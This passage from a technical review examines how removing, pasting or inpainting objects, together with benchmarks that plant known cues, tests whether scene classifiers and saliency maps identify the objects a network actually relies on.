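In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by taking photographs that Places-CNN labelled correctly and removing objects one at a time until the network mislabelled them. At each step they removed the segment whose loss lowered the score for the correct category least. The last correctly labelled image contains roughly the minimum needed for a correct label. For a photograph with 20 segments, this takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of the network, compared with about a million to test every combination.

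They first used segments that software had found from edges and regions. In images of bedrooms, the area of the bed usually remained, and in images of art galleries, the paintings on the walls remained. They then repeated the procedure with the hand-drawn outlines in SUN and counted the objects that remained.

| Scene category | Objects left at the end, with the share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
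| Art gallery | Painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

This is better evidence that Places-CNN uses beds than any overlap with a saliency map, because Zhou and colleagues ran the network on the changed images. Segment size doesn't explain the result. Removing a large segment usually changes an image more than removing a small one, so a procedure that only favoured large segments should have kept the walls.

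In Greene's photographs, 88% of bedrooms contain a bed and 70% contain a window. If the SUN bedrooms are similar, and the survival percentages refer to all bedrooms, the bed survived in almost every bedroom that had one, and the window survived in about 30% of those that had one.

However, an object that survives is necessary only once the others are gone. In the example where either a bed or a lamp is enough, the label changes only when both are removed, so the procedure keeps whichever it would remove last. If removing the bed always lowers the score slightly more than removing the lamp, the lamp always goes first. The bed then survives in 100% of photographs and the lamp in none, although they affect the score almost equally. The gap between 87% and 28% may therefore exaggerate how much more the network relies on beds than on walls.

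Removing the least damaging segment first can also miss the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a bed alone is enough to keep the label, and so are a lamp and a nightstand together. With all three present, removing the bed may do the least damage, because the lamp and nightstand make up for it. The procedure then removes the bed and stops, since removing either remaining object would change the label. It outputs the lamp and nightstand, without showing that the bed alone would have been enough.

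The object labels overlap too. In an art gallery, "painting" and "picture" are probably labels for much the same thing, and an outline drawn around a bookcase may include the books. Merging such labels would raise the figures for art galleries and shorten the list of objects for bookstores.

### Training a network to choose the objects

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Essence*, trained a network to select the objects instead of searching for them in each photograph. A detector draws a box around each object and describes the object with 1,024 numbers for its appearance and four for the box's coordinates. A graph neural network, which updates each object's description using those of the others, sorts the objects into "essential" and "minor". An inpainting network, which fills gaps in an image with plausible content, then erases the minor ones. A classifier labels the scene from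 the resulting image and the graph network's description of the essential objects.

Training minimises

L = classification error + λ · (share of objects kept),

so a larger λ puts more pressure on the system to erase objects. The table shows the effect on Places365.

| λ | Detected objects erased | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 55.25% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 55.22% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 55.21% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 9.57% |
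| 0.9 | 71% | 6.09% |

At the chosen setting of 0.5, the system erased more than half of the detected objects with almost no loss of accuracy. At higher settings accuracy collapsed, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the loss of essential objects. But the system erased only another 6% of objects, a small change for such a large drop in accuracy, so training may instead have gone wrong at those settings.

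Qiu and colleagues trained the final classifier together with the selector, so it could adapt to erased images, and these accuracies therefore don't describe an existing scene classifier. The final classifier also uses the box coordinates of the essential objects in the original photograph. Without these coordinates, accuracy fell from 55.21% to 43.84%.

Their test with a separately trained ResNet-18 addresses the original question more directly. The network labelled 54.74% of the original photographs correctly and 53.95% of the versions with only the essential objects. When the researchers also erased one essential object at random, accuracy fell to 17.11%. People responded similarly in a study with 112 participants. In 98.23% of answers, they placed the original and the version with only the essential objects in the same category, but after an essential object was also erased, only 23.98%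 of answers accepted the image as an example of its category.

The ResNet-18 result shows that the essential objects and the background are sufficient for most of that network's correct answers. It is weaker evidence of necessity, because Qiu and colleagues removed the extra object only after removing the alternatives. The sharp fall could have occurred even if removing the same object from the original photograph would have had little effect. Removing one object from the untouched photographs would have shown whether the network needed it. Erasing an equal area of background would have shown how much of the fall came from the damage to the image.

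The system also never erases the background, which includes walls, floors and anything the detector misses. If a network recognises bathrooms by their tiles, almost any choice of objects will seem sufficient. Testing images with every detected object erased would reveal this, but Qiu and colleagues don't report results for such images.

Erasing objects can also create evidence for a category. When Qiu and colleagues trained the system with the label "bedroom" or "office" for a photograph of a dormitory room, it erased different objects for each label and produced a convincing picture of that category. A dormitory room may look more like a bedroom without its desk. So the network may use an object as evidence against the category even though the system classes that object as minor.

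Qiu and colleagues ranked the detected objects by average saliency and kept as many as their own object selector had kept. ResNet-18 then labelled 32.65% of the images correctly with plain gradients and 34.04% with Guided Backpropagation, against 53.95% with the selector. Saliency was a much poorer guide to which objects preserve the label, but the selector had the advantage of training on labelled scenes for this task. Without a comparison to randomly chosen objects, it is unclear whether saliency helped at all.

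### Removing one kind of object from many photographs

Both of these methods produce a different set of objects for each photograph. To rank object classes, a researcher needs one number for each class. *Visualizing the Effect of Semantic Classes in the Attribution of Scene Recognition* (López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2020) and *Characterizing a scene recognition model by identifying the effect of input features* (Escudero-Viñolo, Bescós and colleagues, 2023) attribute the output of scene recognition models to semantic classes, such as bed or wall, instead of to individual pixels.

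A simple way to compute such a number by removal is

E(o, c) = average of [g(x) − g(x without o)],

where g(x) is the gap between the score for category c and its strongest rival, and the average covers all photographs x of that category that contain the object o. Unlike the ratio that Singh and colleagues used, this compares each photograph with an edited copy of itself, so the lens and the room stay the same.

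Averaging doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If either object in the two-rule dataset is enough for the network to label a scene a bedroom, erasing every bed changes the label in 10 of the 490 bedrooms that had one, or 2%, and the same holds for lamps. Erasing both changes the label in all 500. A ranking based on single removals would put the bed and the lamp near the bottom, although nothing else affects the label.

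The most detailed removal study in this line examined an object classifier rather than a scene classifier. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) trained a network on COCO to decide separately whether each of 80 object classes was present. For a photograph with a keyboard, they made one copy without the keyboard and others that each lacked one of the other objects. A network that recognises keyboards by their appearance should give a lower "keyboard" score to the copy without the keyboard than to any of the others.

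The network broke this condition in 34% of cases. In one photograph, its "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed. The classes that broke the condition most often did not have poor accuracy. The "mouse" classifier, for example, had an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary photographs but broke it in more than 90% of cases.

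The 34% figure comes from a strict test, because one low-scoring copy is enough for a violation and photographs with many objects have more copies. When Shetty and colleagues compared the copy without the object to the average of the other copies, violations fell to 24%. Incomplete removal can add to both figures, since leftover traces of a keyboard, for example, will keep the keyboard score high.

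The corresponding test for a scene classifier would compare the effect of removing the bed from a bedroom with the effect of removing each other object. If a bedroom classifier uses beds as people expect, removing the bed should shrink its gap more than removing the lamp or the curtains. The COCO results give reason not to assume this from high accuracy, but they can't show how often scene classifiers would fail the test, because no single object defines the correct answer for a scene.

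Shetty and colleagues also removed objects to test UperNet, a segmentation model trained on ADE20K. Removing cars noticeably changed how well it outlined roads in 21% of cases and sidewalks in 22%. Removing a plant from its pot changed the model's outline of the pot in 50% of cases, often because the model now labeled the pot a trash can. They consider the model's dependence on cars harmful but its dependence on plants reasonable, since a pot without a plant does look like a trash can. Removing an object can therefore change what the remaining objects look like, as could also happen to a headboard without its bed.

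Removing an object can also affect object rankings that rely on a segmentation model. If a researcher segments the edited photograph again, the model may label the remaining objects differently, so using the annotations from before the edit is safer.

### Pasting objects into other scenes

Removal can test only objects already in the photographs, whereas pasting can test any object, including ones that never occur in the category. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used the units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to decide what to paste.

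The researchers first gave the units more exact names, using formulas of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT instead of the single concepts of Network Dissection. This raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. A unit with the single-concept name "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. In a random sample of 128 units, the researchers judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

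They then picked units that had a large output weight for a scene category but a formula that looked wrong for it. One unit that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". A unit that raised the score for "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Turning the water in a photograph blue changed the answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

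An object ranking would probably have missed both effects. Photographs of clean rooms don't contain igloos, so "igloo" would not appear in the ranking for that class. "Water" would appear in the ranking for the swimming hole whatever the water's colour. The edits therefore show how the classifier decides on images other than the photographs a ranking uses.

Mu and Andreas repeated the tests on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same photographs. Blue water led to "grotto" in many of the networks, which suggests that they learned the association from a bias in those photographs. The igloo's effect did not appear across networks, so that association is probably specific to one ResNet-18. A claim about scene classifiers in general, rather than about one network, needs this kind of repetition.

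When the pasted image was too small, the classifier still predicted the original category. Otherwise, pasting in the igloo changed the prediction quite reliably at different sizes and positions. Another edit, which changed the prediction from "street" to "fire escape", was less reliable.

A pasted object also covers whatever was behind it, so the igloo may have hidden evidence for "corridor". An out-of-place object can also disrupt a network more generally. Shetty and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few such objects to photographs disrupted object detectors. But a general disruption could have led to any of hundreds of other categories, and Mu and Andreas had a reason to expect "clean room". Their result is therefore more convincing than an unpredicted change of label.

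The evidence still consists of selected examples. Mu and Andreas don't report how many edits they tried or how often the prediction failed, and they warn against treating explanations of units as proof of cause and effect. A fuller test would involve choosing the units by a fixed rule, then pasting the predicted object into many photographs and an unrelated object of the same size into the same places.

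### What the edit leaves behind

The crudest way to remove a bed is to paint its area grey. A network might still recognise the bed from the shape of the grey patch, so the test can understate how much the network relies on the bed. It can also overstate this reliance, because few training photographs contain large flat patches, and an unfamiliar patch may lower the score for "bedroom" whatever it covers.

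A rectangular patch hides an object's outline but also covers more of its surroundings. If a bed fills 60% of its box, the other 40% of the erased area is floor, wall or nightstand. Qiu and colleagues erased whole boxes, so some of the effect they attribute to an object may come from its surroundings.

Annotations seldom include everything that an object adds to a photograph. A bed casts a shadow on the floor, and a mirror may show its reflection. Shetty and colleagues widened their outlines slightly, with a dilation factor of 5 on COCO and 7 on ADE20K, which helps with blurred edges but not with a shadow that stretches across the room. A network that recognises the shadow or reflection would give the same answer after the bed was removed, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use beds.

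Zhou and colleagues edited images in the gradient space, which means changing the differences between neighbouring pixels and rebuilding the image from them. This avoids hard edges because a removed object can fade into its surroundings. After many removals, however, most of the room may have faded, leaving an image that no longer resembles a photograph. Places-CNN must still assign one of its 205 categories, so it might classify a lone bed in a blur as "bedroom" only because nothing supports any other category.

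Comparing edits of the same kind removes some of these errors. Suppose erasing the bed lowers the gap by 5 points and erasing a wardrobe of similar size lowers it by 3. If both edits damage the image about equally, the bed accounts for 2 points more than the wardrobe. The bed may account for more than 2 points, since the wardrobe could also be evidence for "bedroom". In their deletion test, Durrieu and colleagues used random crops of similar area for this comparison. Bau and colleagues switched off network units instead, which leaves the photograph intact but shows only that the network needs those units.

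Shetty and colleagues offer two reasons to think that editing artefacts don't explain their findings. Removing most objects had little effect on how the segmentation model outlined the others, and the large effects were confined to particular pairs of objects. They argue that if artefacts were the cause, every removal should have an effect. This rules out a general sensitivity to edited images, but not an artefact peculiar to one object, such as an odd texture where a car was removed from a road.

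The other reason is that the model segmented roads and sidewalks better in unedited photographs that contained cars. Its IoU was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for sidewalks in 258 photographs with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 without. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, but the difference is in the direction expected from the edits.

If the edits captured only artefacts, training on edited images shouldn't help a classifier on real photographs. Shetty and colleagues trained the COCO classifier with randomly chosen objects removed from its training images. Its mean average precision on unedited photographs rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.65 on photographs of single objects and from 0.50 to 0.54 on a separate collection of objects in unusual situations. A second version, trained with a penalty for breaking the condition on scores, reduced violations from 34%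 to 25%.

Many of the objects at the top of scene rankings, such as beds, are among the hardest to remove with this method. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because their inpainting network struggled with larger gaps. They also excluded road, sky and similar large regions. When they trained the segmentation model on images with random objects removed, its average IoU fell from 0.377 to 0.320. They attribute the drop to large objects that are hard to remove, such as beds, sofas and mountains.

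### When the inpainting model puts the bed back

An inpainting model learns from photographs what usually belongs in a gap, so it has learned the same co-occurrence between objects that the researcher is trying to break. For example, if a gap lies between two nightstands and below a headboard, the most plausible content is a bed.

Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, fill the gap with random noise and remove the noise step by step until the area fits its surroundings. They can produce realistic furniture, and this mistake is harder to notice than a smear or a grey patch. *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024) includes examples of trying to recover the part of an album hidden behind a teddy bear. Stable Diffusion could extend the teddy bear instead of completing the album when only the hidden part was masked, and could add new objects when the whole teddy bear was masked. The task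 was to reveal a hidden object, not to test a classifier, but removing a bed also requires filling the space that an object occupied.

The two mistakes would distort a test of a scene classifier in opposite directions. If the model draws another bed, the classifier keeps its answer and the bed seems unnecessary. If the model draws a sofa, the classifier may answer "living room" because of the sofa, and the researcher may attribute the whole change to the missing bed.

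Filling the same hole several times shows the problem. Suppose "bedroom" originally leads its strongest rival by 3 points, and a researcher removes the bed and generates ten fills from different random starts. Six show bare floor and give a lead of −1, three show another bed and give 3, and one shows a sofa and gives −4. The average lead over all ten is −0.1, so removing the bed seems to lower the lead by 3.1 points. Without the three fills that contain a bed, the average is −1.4 and the drop is 4.4 points. With only the bare floors, the drop is 4 points.

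None of these figures is the effect of removing the bed in general, because something always takes its place. A researcher has to specify the replacement, and bare floor is usually the clearest choice for a bed. A person or a detector can then check each fill before the image goes to the scene classifier. The check should cover the whole image if the editing software can also change pixels outside the gap.

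Computer-rendered rooms, like those Müller Karoza and colleagues showed people, need no inpainting. The researcher deletes the bed from the three-dimensional model, and the software recalculates the shadows and reflections and draws the floor that the bed hid. A network trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered rooms, so the researcher should first check that it labels the unedited ones correctly.

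## How do these analyses perform when the true rule is known?

Researchers who edit photographs of bedrooms may conclude that a classifier uses the bed, but they can't check this without knowing the classifier's true rule. To test their methods against a known rule, they can plant one. They build training data in which a cue, such as a pasted object or a stamped tag, predicts the label. They then add or remove the cue in test images to confirm that the trained network depends on it. Finally, they compute saliency maps and check whether the maps highlight the cue.

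The second step is necessary because a network may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly if something else in the images also predicts it. A fair test also needs a network that doesn't use the cue, since otherwise a method that highlights every pasted object would score perfectly. Planted rules provide evidence about networks that training produces, which complements the impossibility theorems about the worst case over all functions.

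### The same images with two sets of labels

The benchmark closest to scene classification is BAM, which Yang and Kim (2019) presented in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut out objects of ten classes, including dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into scenes of ten categories, including bedrooms, bamboo forests and corn fields. The objects were between a third and a half of the scene's size. Every object class appears in every scene category, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained an object from any of the ten classes.

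Each image has two correct labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels. A dog in the image determines the object label but is useless for predicting the scene label, because dogs are equally common in all ten scenes. Both networks receive the same images, so if the map values are higher on the dog for one network than for the other, the difference must come from training and not from the dog's sharp edges, size or position.

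Accuracy on edited images confirmed that the networks rely on different things. Guessing would give 10%.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

The first of the benchmark's three metrics is the model contrast score. Let G be the average saliency inside the object's outline, over all correctly classified images, with each map scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

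contrast = G(object network) − G(scene network).

If a method's maps give the dog an average of 0.7 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, the method's contrast is 0.5. If the average is 0.7 for both, the contrast is zero, even if the maps look convincing.

TCAV, which makes no map, had the highest contrast. It learns a direction in the network's activations from example images of a concept, such as "dog", and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. Grad-CAM was a close second, and the highest of the saliency maps. For a ResNet50, Grad-CAM maps are CAMs without the negative values. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation.

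Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They trained ten scene networks, putting dogs in every image of one scene category for the first network, two categories for the second, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest images had dogs for every network. The table shows accuracy on bamboo forests for five of the networks.

| Scene categories with dogs | With the dog | Without the dog | Drop (points) |
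|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

TCAV and Grad-CAM followed these drops most closely as the dog became more common. The other methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation traced the dog's edges throughout. But the drop is fairly steady up to six categories and then almost disappears. Agreement with it therefore mostly shows that a method separates the first six networks from the last four, and is weaker evidence that the method can rank finer degrees of reliance on the dog.

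The second metric, the input dependence rate, uses only the scene network. Removing the pasted object slightly raised that network's accuracy and, in most images, its confidence. The object should therefore get less saliency than the scenery it covers. The metric is the share of images where this happens, which would be about 50% for randomly chosen regions. Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored highest.

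For the third metric, the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a scene hardly changed any class score. In one example, the vector of scores had a norm of 31.9 and moved by only 0.2. The metric is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's average saliency by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best again, while most of the other methods gave the region much more saliency with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images. Some of this increase may be correct, because parts of the dog could raise a score while other parts lower it by the same amount, and the maps showed only the positive values.

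Plain gradients did well on the second and third metrics but had low contrast on the first, so a single metric is not enough to judge a method. Grad-CAM did well on all three. This is the best support here for basing object rankings on CAMs, though the conditions were favourable. The objects were large enough to locate on a coarse grid, and because they were placed randomly, no two regularly appeared together, as a bed and a lamp often do.

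### Dogs in bamboo and birds in the sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used backgrounds instead of objects as the planted cue. They pasted every dog onto a bamboo forest and every bird onto a sky, then trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from birds. When shown forests and skies with no animal, the network predicted the animal usually paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

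They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps from 15 methods, none of them CAM or Grad-CAM, with two versions of the right answer. The first was a mask with all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this mask, but VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second weighted the mask by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad highest.

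VarGrad's rise from 0.075 to 0.98 shows how much the result depends on which answer is treated as correct. The second version is also easy to score well on without revealing anything about the network, because a method that merely traces edges would trace the same bamboo stems with or without a dog. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the parameter-randomisation test, scored 0.82.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and said whether they would recommend the classifier for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

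| Type of map | Ordinary classifier (median) | Classifier relying on backgrounds (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With two of the three types, people were more sceptical of the defective classifier. Most of those who saw it said the map did not highlight what they expected, though some still recommended it. People were more firmly against a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1 or 2, but they judged it mostly by its visible mistakes rather than by the maps.

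### Forcing a network to use the cue

Accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is sufficient, but the network might also use the dogs and birds. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. (The first author is not the Zhou of the Places dataset.) A map that highlights the dog may therefore be right. Masking out a dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the remaining background still contains information about the dog.

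They make a similar objection to BAM. When a foreground object appears in only one scene category, a scene network could still rely on the scene alone, since the scene predicts the label perfectly. The 19-point drop for bamboo forests when the dog was removed is evidence that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog. Zhou and colleagues object to such removal tests because the edited images are unlike the training data, so a network may fail on them for other reasons.

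Their own solution is to make the other evidence unreliable by reassigning labels. For example, one could flip a coin for each image in a set of photographs of two similar tern species. Heads makes the label "positive" and adds a watermark, while tails makes it "negative" and leaves the photograph unchanged. Species then no longer predicts the label. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r, expected accuracy without the cue is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

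The network may also use the absence of a cue. Suppose a researcher pastes a clock on the left wall in "positive" rooms and on the right wall in "negative" ones. The network could answer "negative" because the left wall is bare, and a map that highlights the bare wall would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count saliency anywhere a cue could have appeared in either category.

Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species with one of five cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy networks passed 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the saliency should fall in the cue's region, but none of the five methods came close consistently. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which is equivalent to CAM in this network. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its saliency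 in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

Low resolution could explain CAM's weak results, because its grid of 7 × 7 cells is coarse compared with a small watermark. But resolution can't explain the weak results of the pixel-based methods.

The maps also failed to track changes in how much a network relied on the cue. A network must have depended more on the cue as its accuracy rose during training, yet only SHAP with the watermark showed a clear and consistent rise. Making the cue more visible didn't reliably improve the maps either. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about why a network gave a "negative" answer.

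In a last test, the researchers let the bird regain some of its value by raising r from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values set a minimum for the cue's share of the credit. Suppose a network is always right with the cue, right half the time with no information, and right at a rate a with the bird alone. The cue adds 1 − 0.5 if it comes first and 1 − a if it comes second. The average of these, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

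cue's share = 1.5 − a.

Since a can't exceed r, the share must be at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. Even SHAP followed the expected decline only for watermarks, and most of the other results didn't follow it at all.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In all these tests, the researchers knew which feature to check. Someone who suspects that a hospital's name tag influences a classifier can collect images with the tag and check whether the maps highlight it, but without that suspicion they may never look at a tagged image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

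They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they tied one category to a cue, which was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the tied category, added the cue, and measured what percentage switched to that category. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of category and cue.

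They then compared maps using SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the hand X-ray results for two of the four methods.

| Maps compared | Better if | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop. | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, cue present, against the cue's true area | high | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
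| Reliant against clean network, cue absent | low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Reliant against clean network, cue present | low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first row shows the test of a suspected cue. The maps matched the tag fairly well but not the blur, although the network relied on both.

The second row tests the case where the user doesn't suspect the cue and has only images without it. Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for the two networks, so its maps gave little sign of the cue. The plain gradient maps did differ, but a user normally has only one network and no clean version to compare it with. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retraining also changes a network's maps.

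To check for false alarms (third row), the researchers also compared the clean network's maps with the tag's true area. With plain gradients, the similarity for hand X-rays was 0.56, not far below the reliant network's 0.65. For dog breeds it was 0.76 for the clean network and 0.71 for the reliant one, so the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments showed the same weakness.

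TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would inspect, gave no sign of a problem.

Two hundred people then rated classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the earlier study. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible false cues. One group saw the training images that most influenced each prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

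| Explanation | Clean, not warned | Clean, warned | Reliant, not warned | Reliant, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject the reliant classifier. The table can be read slightly more favorably, because unwarned participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the clean classifier a median rating of 4 and the reliant one a 3, while the control group showed no such difference. But a rating of 3 indicates only doubt, and a company might still release the product.

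*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It argues that some explanation methods may effectively detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on that task.

Object rankings fall between the two situations. Unlike a TCAV user, a researcher doesn't have to name the cue in advance, because the ranking covers every annotated class. But the cue must appear in the annotated photographs, the maps must be for the category the cue supports, and the annotations must include the cue. Automatic segmentation doesn't guarantee that last condition. In the 2022 study, segmentation algorithms separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the tagged examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

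Soilis (2020) first developed Balayn and colleagues' naming method in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*. The method found the four clues planted to test it, which is encouraging because the test covered the whole process, from the map to a ranked list of names.

However, the method relies on SmoothGrad, which also matched the tag in networks that did not use it, with a similarity of 0.53 for hands and 0.73 for dogs. Suppose a network distinguishes women from men by their clothes, but every photograph of a woman has a date stamped on it. If the maps highlight any sharp text, annotators will name the date for women and never for men, and the date will top the ranking even though the network does not use it. Checking for this error requires a network known not to use the date and photographs in which the date still appears in only one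 category.

### An agent that proposes and tests rules

Recent work replaces the human investigator with a language model that can run experiments. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to build an agent that receives a vision model and a target, such as "vase". The agent writes short programs that find the images with the highest scores, generate new images, edit existing ones and record how the score changes. It then uses the results to propose an attribute that the vision model relies on, such as the presence of flowers.

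The agent then tests its conclusion. A separate copy of the language model writes two sets of descriptions, one for vases with flowers and one for vases without, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it studies the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds, although two to four were usually enough. In one example, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis.

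To measure success, the researchers made 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, including colour, material, background, the state of a nearby object, and the gender of the person wearing a suit. Each model combines a target detector with an attribute detector and lowers the target's score when the attribute is missing, so the rule is built in rather than learned in training. The researchers therefore know the rule for certain and can adjust its strength. However, it is much simpler than the rules a network learns from photographs, where many weak cues may contribute at once.

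Li and colleagues report that the agent's answers improved with further rounds and were significantly better than those of agents that did not check their conclusions. When they applied the agent to ordinary models, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody planted these rules, so the evidence for them comes from the agent's own experiments.

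The agent changes images and observes the output, so it avoids the errors of saliency maps and needs no list of object classes. It can still confuse an object with its companion because image generators, like inpainting models, tend to add whatever usually belongs in a scene. Suppose a scene classifier uses only beds, and the agent tests whether it uses bedside lamps. The generator might draw a bed in nine of ten rooms with a bedside lamp, but in only two of ten rooms without one. The scores would differ sharply, and the agent would wrongly accept the lamp hypothesis. Keeping the bed in both sets would expose the mistake, but the agent would first have to identify the bed as a possible cause. The agent can also test only attributes that the language model suggests and the generator can draw, which makes it harder to detect reliance on a wide-angle lens than on a crosswalk.

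### Whether planted cues are too easy

Results with planted cues may reveal little about natural scenes. A watermark is small, has sharp edges and looks the same in every image, whereas a bed varies in shape and colour and comes with pillows, a headboard and a lamp. Yang and Kim reply that their benchmark is a simpler version of the real task. A method that fails it is therefore likely to fail on real photographs too, although passing does not guarantee success there.

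The reply is sound for false alarms, because a method that highlights a tag the network ignores will probably also highlight conspicuous objects the network ignores. It is less convincing for missed cues, because planted cues are not always easier to find than real objects. Blur has no outline, and a small watermark is a poor fit for a CAM's coarse grid. A bed covers several cells of that grid, so CAM might highlight a bed even though it failed to concentrate on a watermark.

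The reply also gives little reason to trust methods that pass. Grad-CAM's good results on BAM come from images where objects are placed independently of the scene and of each other. In bedrooms, the difficulty is telling an object the classifier uses from an unused one that appears alongside it, and none of the image benchmarks above includes such a pair.

Zhou and colleagues built a text dataset with a known rule. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed the articles in one half of each review to "a" or "the" according to the label. In the other half, they chose "a" or "the" at random. They then measured attention weights, which some researchers interpret as the importance of each word. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average and the random articles 5.9%, though each group made up only about 4% of the words. When the informative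 articles came second, they received 12.0%, and the random articles received about as much. The networks were over 97% accurate in both cases, so they had learned which half to use, but the attention weights didn't reliably show this.

A similar test for scenes would label photographs of rooms "A" or "B" by coin flip and paste a clock into every "A" photograph. A vase would go into 90% of the "A" photographs, always beside the clock, and into 10% of the "B" photographs. A network that used only the vase would be right 90% of the time, so one that was right almost every time would have to use the clock. Removing each object in turn would show how much the network also relied on the vase. If removing the vase had almost no effect but the vase still ranked level with the clock, the ranking would be overstating the vase's importance because it appears beside the clock.
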